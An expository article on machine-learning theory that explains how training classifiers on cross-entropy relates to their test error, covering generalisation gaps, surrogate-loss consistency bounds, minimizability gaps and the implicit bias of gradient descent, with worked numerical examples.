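# Training on cross-entropy and testing on accuracy: what the mismatch does to generalisation

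## What is trained and what is tested

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Engineers usually train one by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its cross-entropy is low on a set of labelled examples. They then judge it by how often it mislabels examples it was not trained on. *PACMAN* (Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida, 2021) points out that most theoretical work on generalisation ignores this change of measure. Theorists typically take one loss, often the error rate, and study how far its value on the training data can be from its value on new data. This tells practitioners only part of what they want to know, because they train on one measure and test on another.

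### Scores, probabilities and two losses

Take an input x and K possible labels. The classifier, whether a linear model or a deep network, first computes K raw numbers z_1, …, z_K, one per label. These are the scores, or logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Every p_k is positive, and the p_k sum to one. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability, which is also the label with the highest score. With only two labels, the probabilities and the prediction depend only on the margin m, which is the true label's score minus the other label's score. The true label's probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

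Let y be the true label. The *log-loss* on this example is −ln p_y. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on y, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero. Grosse's *Training a Classifier* gives a loss of 4.6 when the true label has probability 0.01, and 11.5 when it has probability 0.00001. The *0-1 loss* is 1 if the top-ranked label differs from y and 0 if it matches. With two labels, both of those predictions have a 0-1 loss of 1.

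The empirical average of a loss is its mean over a finite sample, such as the training set, and the population average is its mean over the whole distribution that produces the data. We can't compute the population average directly, so we estimate it on a held-out test set. The average log-loss is the cross-entropy, and the average 0-1 loss is the *error rate*, or one minus accuracy. Below, L stands for average log-loss and E for error rate, with a subscript showing which data the average is over.

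Cross-entropy and accuracy have different optima. Vera and colleagues show that population cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities equal the true frequencies of the labels given each input. Error is lowest for the Bayes classifier, which always picks the most probable label, whatever its exact frequency. A model that minimised cross-entropy would also make as few errors as possible, because its top label would always be the Bayes classifier's choice. Real models don't reach that minimum, and how much error the shortfall allows depends on further conditions.

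### Ordinary gaps and a mixed one

*Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification* (2021) uses the standard definition of the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's population risk and its empirical risk under the same loss. Each measure has its own gap, E_test − E_train for errors and L_test − L_train for log-loss.

Someone who watches the training loss fall and then reports test error is comparing across the two. Call the difference E_test − L_train the *mixed gap*. Adding and subtracting the training error splits it:

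E_test − L_train = (E_test − E_train) + (E_train − L_train)

Only the first bracket is a generalisation gap. The second compares two losses on the same training examples, so anyone can compute it without the test set.

*A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports results for LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes. In the baseline run, the training error was 0.00%, the test error 7.74%, the training loss 0.0733 and the test loss 0.3895. The error gap is therefore 0.0774. If the loss is plain cross-entropy in natural logarithms, the log-loss gap is 0.3162 and the mixed gap, test error minus training loss, is 0.0041.

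That last figure is small because the test error, 0.0774, happens to lie close to the training loss, 0.0733, not because the network generalises almost perfectly. Four more runs, which started with larger batches and then switched to the baseline's batch size, have mixed gaps between 0.0002 and 0.0049, though the network gets at least 7.5% of test images wrong in each. Worse, the mixed gap depends on the units. With logarithms to base 2, the baseline's training loss becomes 0.106 and its mixed gap becomes −0.028. Because its sign can change with the base of the logarithm, the mixed gap is a poor measure of generalisation, at least until someone accounts for the second bracket.

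### Why engineers do not minimise errors directly

Training on the error rate would remove the mismatch, but the first obstacle is gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern training. At each step, it calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. But a tiny change in a weight almost never changes which label the model predicts. As Grosse explains, the derivative of the 0-1 loss is therefore zero everywhere except on the decision boundary, where the loss jumps and has no derivative, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

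So engineers substitute a *surrogate loss* that is easier to optimise. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe replacing the error count with softmax cross-entropy, after which we "cross our fingers and hope to do well in evaluation".

One clear merit of log-loss as a replacement is that a confidently wrong prediction produces a strong correction. Its derivative with respect to the score for class k is p_k, or p_k − 1 if k is the true label. Grosse compares this with squared error on the probabilities, for a positive example with a score of −5. The model assigns the true label a probability of only about 0.0067, yet the derivative of the squared error is about −0.0066. The derivative of log-loss is about −0.993, some 150 times as large in magnitude.

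For linear classifiers, which separate two labels with a flat boundary, finding the fewest training errors without gradients is easy when some boundary gets every example right. When no boundary does, as on noisy data, the problem is NP-hard as the number of input features grows. No known algorithm solves such problems in manageable time on large instances, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. He and Little (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, present an exact method whose running time grows as N^(D+1), for N examples with D features. With 150 examples and three features, it takes at most 1.2 seconds, while they estimate that an earlier exact method would take about 317 years. With ten features instead of three, scaling the 1.2 seconds by the same formula gives roughly 65 million years.

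He and Little could run their method only on small data sets, but on most of these the exact solution also had higher test accuracy than the usual approximate methods. The error count seems to be a good training target for linear models, but minimising it exactly takes too much computation on larger data sets.

In the worst case, even an approximate answer is computationally hard to find. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) recounts how successive proofs ruled out guaranteeing 261/262 of the best achievable accuracy, then 84/85, then barely more than half, and it proves a stronger result. Even if a very simple rule, of the form "feature 3 is present and feature 8 is absent", fits 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on 51% of them. Always answering with the more common label is already right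 on at least half.

These results concern algorithms that must output a linear classifier. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) drops that restriction. If certain lattice problems used in modern cryptography are hard, then no efficient algorithm can output a classifier of any kind that does noticeably better than guessing, even on data where the best linear classifier's error rate shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows.

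Assumptions about the inputs make low error easier to reach, but only up to a point. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, study inputs that follow a standard bell curve in d dimensions and boundaries that pass through the origin. In this setting, efficient algorithms can get within a constant multiple of the lowest error. But under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm reaches the lowest error plus 1/(log d)^(1/2+c), for any positive c.

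Minimising the log-loss of a linear classifier is a convex problem, so gradient descent solves it efficiently. The hardness theorems therefore apply to it as they do to any efficient method, so on some data the linear classifier with the lowest log-loss must make far more errors than the best linear classifier. Huang and Juba cite an earlier result showing that, for bell-curve inputs, minimising a convex surrogate of this type cannot guarantee an error within any fixed multiple of the best linear classifier's error, because the unavoidable factor grows (slowly) as that error shrinks.

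This should probably not worry someone training a neural network much. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, say practitioners use cross-entropy because of computational hardness, which is a fair explanation for linear models on noisy data. But the hard instances are worst cases, and large networks behave differently. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, describe earlier experiments in which gradient descent on a surrogate loss brought networks to almost zero training error on standard image datasets, even with randomised labels. Training on the surrogate therefore nearly minimised the training error as well. For such networks, the more pressing reason to train on log-loss seems to be that accuracy provides no useful gradient.

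### An inequality that always holds

Log-loss limits how many errors a classifier can make. If the top-ranked label is wrong, it has at least as much probability as the true label. The two probabilities sum to at most 1, so the true label has probability at most 1/2. Each error therefore adds at least ln 2, about 0.693, to the total log-loss.

Every mistake therefore costs at least ln 2, and a correct answer never costs less than zero. Averaging over any set of examples gives

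E ≤ L / ln 2

This bound holds for any number of labels and any model, on training data, test data or the whole population, as long as both sides are computed on the same data. Dziugaite and Roy use the two-label case when they divide the logistic loss (log-loss with two labels) by log 2 to get an upper bound on the 0-1 loss.

The bound is often far above the actual error rate. A model that gives both of two labels probability 1/2 has a log-loss of ln 2, and the inequality then allows an error rate of 100%. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% requires a log-loss below 0.07. In the LeNet-5 baseline, the test loss of 0.3895 guarantees an error rate of at most 56%, and the actual rate was 7.74%. The bound is tight only when the model gives the true label a probability near 1/2 on every mistake and near 1 on every correct answer. Sharper guarantees relate the excess error to the excess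 loss, where excess means the distance above the lowest attainable value. Mohri and Zhong (2026) note in *Linear-Core Surrogates* that, for the logistic loss, these guarantees bound the excess error only by the square root of the excess loss.

A low error rate, however, does not put an upper limit on the average log-loss. One mistake in a million predictions can make the average arbitrarily large if the model gives the true label a small enough probability.

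The inequality, applied to the training set, also keeps the second bracket of the mixed gap, E_train − L_train, between −L_train and about 0.44 × L_train. When the training loss is tiny, this bracket is too, and the mixed gap is nearly the ordinary error gap. In the LeNet-5 runs, the training loss was small in absolute terms but about as large as the test error, so the two nearly cancelled.

### The same decisions at a different loss

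Multiplying all of a model's scores by the same positive constant c does not change their order, so every decision and the error rate on every data set stay the same. The log-loss does change. With two labels, an example whose margin was m before scaling now has a log-loss of ln(1 + exp(−cm)). As c grows, this loss falls towards zero if the model classified the example correctly (m > 0) and rises roughly in proportion to c if it did not (m < 0).

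A model with no training errors can always lower its training loss by scaling up its scores. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) calls a change to the weights naïve loss minimisation if it multiplies the scores on every input by the same constant c > 1 and lowers the total training loss. In many networks this change is easy to make. If a network has L layers, ReLU units and no bias terms (constants added at each layer), multiplying all its weights by 1 + α multiplies its scores by (1 + α)^L. Prieto and colleagues found that gradient descent does move this way in small networks learning modular arithmetic. Once training accuracy reached 100%, the updates to the output layers had a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 with the pure scaling direction, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction.

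Rescaling the scores is a further problem for the mixed gap, because it can change the gap without changing the test error. The LeNet-5 baseline classified every training image correctly, so rescaling its scores could put its training loss anywhere between 0 and ln 10 (about 2.30). Its mixed gap could then be anywhere between 0.077 and −2.23, while its test error would stay at 7.74%.

A small example shows how far log-loss and error can disagree on test data alone. Two models assign probabilities to two possible labels on each of ten test points, and a point counts as an error when the true label gets less than 1/2. Model A gives the true label 0.99 on nine points and 0.0001 on the tenth. Model B gives it 0.6 on seven points and 0.4 on three.

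| Model | Probability of the true label | Average log-loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 on nine points, 0.0001 on one | 0.93 | 10% |
| B | 0.6 on seven points, 0.4 on three | 0.63 | 30% |
| A, scores halved | 0.91 on nine points, 0.0099 on one | 0.55 | 10% |

Model B has a lower log-loss than model A but makes three times as many errors. A's nine correct answers each add 0.01 to its total loss, and its single mistake adds 9.21, or 99% of the total. B's mistakes add only 0.92 each, but its correct answers add 0.51 each.

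With two labels, a model has classified a point correctly if its log-loss on that point is below ln 2, and incorrectly if it is above. The average log-loss doesn't show how many points were classified correctly, because one loss of 9.21 can outweigh many small differences on other points, while the error rate counts it as a single mistake.

The third row halves all of A's scores. Its decisions are the same as before, including the one mistake, but the log-loss on that mistake is now 4.62 and the average falls to 0.55, below B's. Rescaling B's scores would not put it back ahead, since its lowest log-loss at any scale is 0.61. So in this example the loss ranked the models wrongly only because A's scores were too large. A's original scores do no harm to someone who needs only the label, but someone who bets according to the probabilities would lose almost all their money on the tenth point.

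## When a low log-loss guarantees few errors

The inequality E ≤ L / ln 2 is of little use when labels are noisy. Suppose one of two labels has probability 0.7 at every input. The lowest possible population log-loss is then 0.611. A model that reaches this minimum always picks the likelier label and has an error rate of 30%, but the inequality only guarantees that its error rate is at most 88%. A more useful guarantee is stated in terms of how far each loss is above its own lowest possible value over the population. Let L* and E* be these lowest values, ΔL = L − L* the excess log-loss, and ΔE = E − E* the excess error.

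### The lowest possible log-loss

At an input x, let η_k be the true probability of label k and p_k the model's. The expected log-loss at x is −Σ η_k ln p_k, which splits into two sums:

−Σ η_k ln p_k = −Σ η_k ln η_k + Σ η_k ln(η_k / p_k)

The first sum is the entropy of the label at x. It measures how unpredictable the label is, and no choice of model changes it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p_k = η_k for every label. Averaging over the inputs gives

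L = conditional entropy of the label + expected KL divergence

L* is therefore the conditional entropy, which a model reaches only by predicting the true probabilities. ΔL is the expected KL divergence between those probabilities and the model's. Zhang (2004) derives this for two labels in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* and notes that the same divergence appears in all maximum-likelihood estimation.

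A model can reach E* even if its probabilities are far from the true ones. With two labels, let η be the true probability of the first label and p the model's estimate of it. The model makes the best possible decision whenever p is on the same side of 1/2 as η.

When η = 0.7, as before, a model with p = 0.9 is badly overconfident, with an excess log-loss of 0.154, but it picks the right label. A model with p = 0.49 has a smaller excess log-loss, 0.090, but picks the wrong label, so it errs on 70% of such inputs instead of 30%. If ΔL is small enough, though, mistakes like the second model's must be rare.

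### From excess log-loss to excess error

Suppose the model picks the less likely of the two labels for an input. Its error probability there is max(η, 1 − η), while the lowest possible is min(η, 1 − η), so the excess error is |2η − 1|, or 2|η − 1/2|. Because 1/2 lies between η and p in this case, |η − 1/2| is at most |η − p|, and the excess error is at most 2|η − p|. This bound also holds when the model picks the more likely label, because the excess error is then zero.

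The next step is Pinsker's inequality, which has a short proof for two labels. By Taylor's theorem, the KL divergence at x equals (η − p)² / (2z(1 − z)) for some z between η and p. Because z(1 − z) is at most 1/4, the divergence is at least 2(η − p)².

It remains to average over the inputs. The mean of |η − p| is at most the square root of the mean of (η − p)², which is at most √(ΔL / 2). Putting the steps together,

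ΔE ≤ 2 × mean of |η − p| ≤ √(2ΔL)

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses this chain, with the mean squared error of the probabilities as the middle link.

An excess log-loss of 0.02 nats (the unit of log-loss when the logarithm is natural) allows up to 20 percentage points of excess error, and 0.0002 nats allows up to 2. A guarantee ten times tighter therefore requires an excess log-loss a hundred times smaller.

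These figures have very little slack. Suppose η is 0.6 at every input and the model gives the likelier label a probability just under 1/2. The model then misclassifies 60% of examples, when the lowest possible error rate is 40%. Its excess error is therefore 20 percentage points, and its excess log-loss is 0.0201.

The constant is the same for any number of labels. Suppose label a is truly the most likely but the model ranks b first. The excess error is η_a − η_b. Since p_a ≤ p_b, this is at most |η_a − p_a| + |η_b − p_b|, which is at most the sum of |η_k − p_k| over all labels. The general form of Pinsker's inequality bounds that sum by the square root of twice the KL divergence, so ΔE ≤ √(2ΔL).

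As with the simpler inequality, the converse does not hold, so a model can have a high log-loss even when ΔE is zero. If η = 0.9 everywhere, a model with p = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰ makes the best decision at every input, but its log-loss is about 23, while the lowest possible is 0.325.

The bound is also hard to apply in practice because nobody knows L* for a real data set. We can estimate a model's log-loss on test data, but without the conditional entropy we can't tell how much of it is excess. The exception is when the input determines the label. Then L* and E* are both zero and ΔL is the whole log-loss, but the simpler inequality E ≤ L / ln 2 is stronger whenever L is below 0.96. The square-root bound is mainly useful in proofs, where a theorist who shows that a training procedure drives ΔL towards zero can conclude that ΔE goes to zero as well.

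### Which other losses carry a guarantee

Log-loss is one of many surrogates. With two labels, most of them are functions φ(m) of the margin. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, uses the exponential loss, exp(−m). Zhang found a way to analyse all the convex surrogates together.

Zhang's argument rests on the cheapest way to be wrong. If a convex loss has its lowest expected value on the correct side of zero, then among all scores on the wrong side none costs less than a score of exactly zero. So it is enough to know the excess loss of a zero score for each η. If that excess is at least (|η − 1/2| / c)^s for every η, then

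ΔE ≤ 2c × (excess surrogate loss)^(1/s)

For log-loss, s = 2 and c = 1/√2, so the bound is again √(2ΔL). For the hinge loss, s = 1 and c = 1/2, so the excess error is at most the excess hinge loss.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, determined exactly which surrogates carry any guarantee. They call a loss classification-calibrated if, whenever η differs from 1/2, forcing the score to have the wrong sign raises the lowest achievable expected loss. They prove that a loss has this property exactly when it is a consistent surrogate, meaning that on every data distribution, if the excess loss goes to zero, so does the excess error. Despite its name, the property does not mean that the scores give calibrated probabilities. The hinge loss is a consistent surrogate, but the score that minimises it is +1 whether η is 0.51 or 0.99. Zhang points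 out that such a score gives no reliable information about how confident the prediction is.

A convex loss passes the test if and only if it is differentiable at m = 0 and its derivative there is negative. Bartlett and colleagues give an example of a loss that fails because it has a kink at zero. It equals exp(−2m) for m ≤ 0 and exp(−m) for m > 0, so it is convex and always decreasing. But for every η between 1/3 and 2/3, the score with the lowest expected loss is exactly zero, so minimising the loss perfectly doesn't reveal which label is more likely.

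Bartlett and colleagues also computed the best possible guarantee for each loss. Suppose the likelier label has probability (1 + θ)/2. Picking the other label then costs θ in excess error. For a convex consistent surrogate, the *ψ-transform* is the least excess loss that this mistake can come with:

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − (lowest expected loss when η = (1 + θ)/2)

For log-loss, φ(0) is ln 2 and the lowest expected loss is the entropy, so

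ψ(θ) = ((1 + θ)/2) ln(1 + θ) + ((1 − θ)/2) ln(1 − θ)

"Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds" proves that ψ(ΔE), where ΔE is the excess error, never exceeds the excess surrogate loss. It also proves that no larger function can replace ψ, because for every θ between 0 and 1, some distribution and classifier have an excess error of θ and an excess loss arbitrarily close to ψ(θ).

For small θ, the log-loss transform is close to θ²/2, and replacing it with θ²/2 gives the square-root bound. The two bounds differ noticeably only when the excess log-loss is large. For an excess log-loss of 0.495, the exact transform limits the excess error to 90 percentage points, while the square-root bound limits it to 99.

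| Loss | ψ(θ) | Excess error allowed by an excess loss of 0.02 | Excess error allowed by an excess loss of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | ((1 + θ)/2) ln(1 + θ) + ((1 − θ)/2) ln(1 − θ) | 19.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Exponential, exp(−m) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 19.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Truncated quadratic, max(0, 1 − m)² | θ² | 14.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | θ | 2.0 points | 0.02 points |

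An excess hinge loss of 0.02 may be much harder to reach than an excess log-loss of 0.02, so the table may overstate the hinge loss's large advantage. The hinge guarantee also doesn't extend easily to more than two labels. One common approach trains a separate hinge classifier for each label ("this label or not") and picks the label with the highest score. Zhang notes that this fails wherever every label has a probability below 1/2. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the ideal classifiers all give a score of −1 ("not this label"), so the scores are tied and can't identify the most likely label. In a second 2004 paper, *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods*, Zhang works out conditions under which surrogates for several labels are consistent. Softmax cross-entropy is consistent, as the derivation from Pinsker's inequality implies.

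### Data with little noise

The guarantee from a low log-loss is weakest when the two labels are almost equally likely for most inputs, because a tiny error in the predicted probability is then enough to change the decision. It improves if such inputs are rare.

The strictest version of this assumption is Massart's noise condition, under which η is always at least some distance α from 1/2. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) shows that under this condition the excess error is at most a constant times the excess loss, with no square root. For log-loss the constant is 1 / (ln 2 − h), where h is the entropy of a label with probability 1/2 − α. If the likelier label always has a probability of at least 0.9, the constant is 2.72. An excess log-loss of 0.02 then allows 5.4 points of excess error, compared with 20 under the square-root bound, and 0.0002 allows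 0.05 points, compared with 2. With no noise, α is 1/2, h is zero and the constant is 1/ln 2, which gives the inequality E ≤ L / ln 2 again.

A milder condition, due to Mammen and Tsybakov, lets some inputs come arbitrarily close to 1/2 as long as there are few of them. The share of inputs with η within ε of 1/2 (but not equal to it) must be at most a constant times ε^β. Bartlett and colleagues prove a bound for this case, and for log-loss it works out as

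ΔE ≤ constant × ΔL^((β + 1)/(β + 2))

When β = 0, the condition always holds and the exponent is 1/2. The exponent rises to 2/3 at β = 1 and approaches 1 as β grows. The better bound holds whenever the data satisfy the condition, even if β is unknown and the training is unchanged.

How much this helps depends on the task. Classifying clear photographs of everyday objects probably comes close to meeting Massart's condition, because almost every picture has one obvious label, but predicting whether a patient will relapse within a year probably doesn't.

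### Why smooth losses pay a square root

Without such an assumption, the square root is unavoidable for log-loss because of the loss's shape near its minimum. Let the likelier label have probability (1 + θ)/2, with θ small. The score that minimises the expected log-loss is then about 2θ. A smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, so moving the score from 2θ down to zero raises the expected loss by only about θ²/2. Moving it below zero changes the decision, which raises the error rate by θ. With hinge loss, by contrast, the best score is 1 however small θ is, and the expected loss rises in a straight line with slope θ as the score drops to zero. A wrong decision therefore raises both the expected hinge loss and the error rate by at least θ.

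In *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) prove that if a convex margin loss is twice continuously differentiable, with a non-zero slope and positive curvature at zero, the best bound on the excess error grows like the square root of the excess loss when the excess loss is small. They prove the same for softmax cross-entropy with any number of labels. Earlier work had shown that consistent piecewise-linear surrogates, such as the hinge loss, have linear bounds. Soft error, discussed later as a training loss, also has a linear bound, but the bound's constant grows with the number of labels.

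The Linear-Core losses of Mohri and Zhong are smooth everywhere and have a linear bound, so smoothness alone does not cause the square root. The 2024 theorem requires curvature at zero, so a twice-differentiable loss with a linear bound must have none there. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) describes another construction, which pairs a convex smooth loss with a specially designed rule for turning scores into labels. It works for any target loss with finitely many values. Researchers had believed that a convex loss could not have both smoothness and a linear bound.

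A linear bound does not by itself mean fewer errors, because the guarantee also depends on how small the excess loss gets with the data available. For logistic regression on n examples with d features, Wu and colleagues show, under assumptions that include a correct model, that gradient descent stopped at the right moment achieves an excess log-loss roughly proportional to d/n. Taking the square root bounds the excess error at order √(d/n). A surrogate with a linear bound has no better guarantee if its own excess loss falls only like √(d/n).

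### When the model class is too small

Everything so far compares a model with the best of all possible functions. In practice we search a restricted class, such as linear classifiers, and training can at best find the member with the lowest log-loss. If the class doesn't contain the true probabilities, ΔL stays above zero even for that member, and the bound allows errors that no amount of data or computation can remove. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) stress that the consistency results of Zhang and of Bartlett and colleagues depend on the class containing a best possible classifier.

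For log-loss, even that is not always enough. Zhang gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.999 and a class of only two models, one giving heads probability 1 and the other 0.1. The first model predicts heads and errs on 0.1% of tosses, the lowest possible rate, but its log-loss is infinite because it gives tails probability 0. The second predicts tails and errs on 99.9% of tosses, but its log-loss is only 2.30. With enough data, minimising log-loss almost always selects the second model.

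A failure can also occur with finite loss in an ordinary linear model. Suppose each input is a single number x, and a classifier with a single weight w predicts the sign of wx. It gives the label +1 probability 1 / (1 + exp(−wx)). In the population, 90% of examples have x = 1 and label +1, and the other 10% have x = 20 and label −1. Both inputs are positive, so every classifier in the class predicts the same label for all examples. The error rate is therefore 10% if w is positive and 90% if w is negative.

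The log-loss as a function of w is

L(w) = 0.9 ln(1 + exp(−w)) + 0.1 ln(1 + exp(20w))

| Weight w | Log-loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.06 | 0.678 | 90% |
| 0.06 | 0.744 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.28 | 10% |

The log-loss is lowest near w = −0.06, so perfect training gives a classifier that is wrong on nine tenths of the data. At w = 0, the model gives both labels probability 1/2, so each example's effect on the gradient is proportional to its x. The group at x = 1 pushes w up by a total of 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the group at x = 20 pushes it down by 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1. The smaller group has the larger effect because its x is twenty times as large. At the optimum, the true label has probability 0.77 at x = 20 and 0.485 at x = 1, so the model narrowly misclassifies every example at x = 1.

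More data wouldn't help, since this is the exact population optimum. Changing to the hinge loss wouldn't help either, despite its linear bound, because its optimum, w = −0.05, also errs on 90%. The example doesn't contradict any of the theorems. Since x determines the label, L* is zero and the whole 0.678 is excess log-loss, which is far too much to guarantee a usefully low error rate.

### Guarantees for a particular class

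In 2022, Awasthi and colleagues began a line of work on *H-consistency bounds*, guarantees that take into account the class of models, H. Zhong's *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) explains why ordinary consistency guarantees little for a restricted class, and recounts experiments by Long and Servedio in which inconsistent losses suited to the class did significantly better than a consistent one. Mao and colleagues proved the first H-consistency bounds for cross-entropy in 2023.

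Let L*_H and E*_H be the lowest log-loss and the lowest error rate that any model in H reaches on the population. For every model in H, the bound is

(E − E*_H) + M_error ≤ √(2 × ((L − L*_H) + M_log))

The guarantee has the same square root as before and the same constant for any number of labels. It requires that the hypothesis class treat all labels alike and that each label's score be able to take any real value at each input.

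The new quantities M_log and M_error are *minimizability gaps*. L*_H is the log-loss when a single model must handle all inputs. M_log is L*_H minus the average log-loss when the best member of H is chosen separately for each input. M_error is the same difference for the error rate. Neither can be negative.

In the outlier example, L*_H is 0.678. If we could choose w separately at each input, a large positive w at x = 1 and a large negative w at x = 20 would bring the loss as close to zero as we like, so M_log is also 0.678. The lowest error rate is 10% with a single w and zero with separate choices, so M_error is 0.10. The trained model, w = −0.06, has the lowest log-loss in the class, so L − L*_H is zero and the right-hand side depends only on M_log. It comes to √(2 × 0.678), or 1.16, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Using the exact ψ-transform instead of the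 square root lowers the bound on the error rate to 99.6%. The actual rate is 90%.

So an H-consistency bound doesn't make up for a poor hypothesis class. Mao and colleagues (2024) state that driving L down to L*_H cannot in general guarantee that E falls to E*_H, and that linear models are a well-known example. The bound does describe the obstacle precisely, through its gap terms. Two surrogates with the same square-root rate can have different gaps, and Mao and colleagues argue that these gaps, together with the dependence on the number of labels, should guide the choice between them.

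The gap is also a finer measure than the more familiar approximation error, the distance from L*_H to L*. Suppose the scores for ten labels must lie between −2 and 2. Then even where the label is certain, the log-loss is at least ln(1 + 9 exp(−4)), or about 0.15. This floor counts towards the approximation error but not towards the gap, because it is the same whether one model handles all inputs or each input gets its own model. Zhong's thesis extends the bounds to classes with limited scores like these, where the original requirement on the scores fails.

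### What a large network changes

Both gaps are zero if H contains every possible function, or if some model in H reaches L* and some model reaches E*. Adding just one parameter to the outlier example makes both gaps zero. With a constant b, the score wx + b can be positive at x = 1 and negative at x = 20, so the model makes no errors. Scaling w and b up together then brings the log-loss as close to zero as we like.

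A large neural network can represent far more complicated functions than this, so for most tasks its gaps are probably small, if not exactly zero. In the 2024 paper, Mao and colleagues similarly describe the zero-gap case as particularly relevant to complex networks. When the gaps are zero, the bound reduces to ΔE ≤ √(2ΔL), so a network whose population log-loss is close to the minimum must also have an error rate close to the minimum. The failures of small linear models therefore give little reason to distrust log-loss as a training target for such a network.

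But the guarantee applies to population log-loss, which is harder to estimate from the training set when the model class is richer. Suppose that in a two-class problem, one label in ten is wrong at random. The conditional entropy is then 0.325, and no model can have a lower population log-loss. A large network can still memorise the wrong labels and bring its training log-loss close to zero. Once the training log-loss is well below 0.325, the network has fitted noise, and its training log-loss no longer shows how large ΔL is.

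Zhang dealt with this for kernel methods, which can also approximate almost any function, by letting the class grow with the number of examples and penalising complexity. The population loss of the trained model then still converges to the lowest possible value. Wu and colleagues get the same result for logistic regression with more features than examples by stopping gradient descent early. Their stopping time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so the theorem describes what a well-tuned stopping time can achieve.

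## Why test log-loss can rise while test error falls

If training continues after a network classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent keeps changing the weights, because each true label still has a probability below 1 and the training log-loss is therefore above zero. For linear classifiers, theorists have worked out what these late changes do to the weights, and the result explains how test log-loss can rise while test error falls.

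### Where gradient descent goes on separable data

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed plain gradient descent for a linear classifier with weight vector w in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. The data have two labels, and some linear boundary separates the two classes without error. If we reverse the sign of every input x whose label is −1, each example's margin is w·x, and the classifier is correct when the margin is positive.

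No finite w minimises the training log-loss on separable data. Let u be any vector that separates the examples. A small step in the direction u raises every margin, so it lowers the loss on every example. The slope of the total loss in that direction is therefore negative at every w, and the gradient is never zero. With a small enough step size, gradient descent still drives the gradient towards zero, which is possible only if every margin goes to infinity. So the training loss tends to zero while the norm of w grows without limit.

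In a model with a single weight w and a single training example with x = 1, the log-loss is close to exp(−w) once the margin is large. Gradient descent then raises w at a rate also close to exp(−w), with time t measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Solving dw/dt = exp(−w) gives w = ln(t + constant), so the weight grows like log t and the training loss falls like 1/t.

With many examples, the ones nearest the boundary come to dominate. When one example has a margin of ln t and another has a margin of 2 ln t, they contribute to the gradient in proportion to 1/t and 1/t². Late in training, almost the whole gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, and w turns towards a combination of those examples alone. Soudry and colleagues prove that

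w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its direction defines the *maximum-margin separator*, the separating boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. A hard-margin support vector machine computes the same boundary. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set, and in degenerate cases it grows at most like log log t. The limiting direction does not depend on the starting weights, and a similar theorem covers softmax cross-entropy with several labels.

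The preference for the maximum-margin separator over the other boundaries that fit the data comes from gradient descent, not from the log-loss, which has no term that rewards a large margin relative to the norm. Researchers call such a preference an *implicit bias*.

Because ρ(t) is bounded while ŵ ln t keeps growing, the direction of w differs from that of ŵ by an amount of order 1/log t, which shrinks very slowly. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the training loss falls by a factor of about a thousand, but the error in the direction only halves. The boundary can therefore keep moving and changing some decisions long after the training loss has become tiny.

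### One misclassified test point

Suppose the maximum-margin separator gets a test point wrong, so that ŵ·x = −a for some positive a. After t steps the point's margin is about −a ln t, and its log-loss is

ln(1 + exp(a ln t)) = ln(1 + t^a) ≈ a ln t

For a test point that the separator classifies correctly, with ŵ·x = +a, the log-loss is ln(1 + t^(−a)), which tends to zero. The losses on misclassified points add up to a sum that grows like log t, so a single mistake is enough to make the average test loss grow without limit.

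The test loss can rise while the number of mistakes falls. In the following invented example, a is 0.4 for every test point and the remainder ρ(t) is negligible, but the boundary moves enough to correct a fifth of the mistakes.

| | Step 1,000 | Step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss on each correct answer | 0.061 | 0.004 |
| Log-loss on each mistake | 2.82 | 5.53 |
| Error rate | 10% | 8% |
| Average log-loss | 0.34 | 0.45 |

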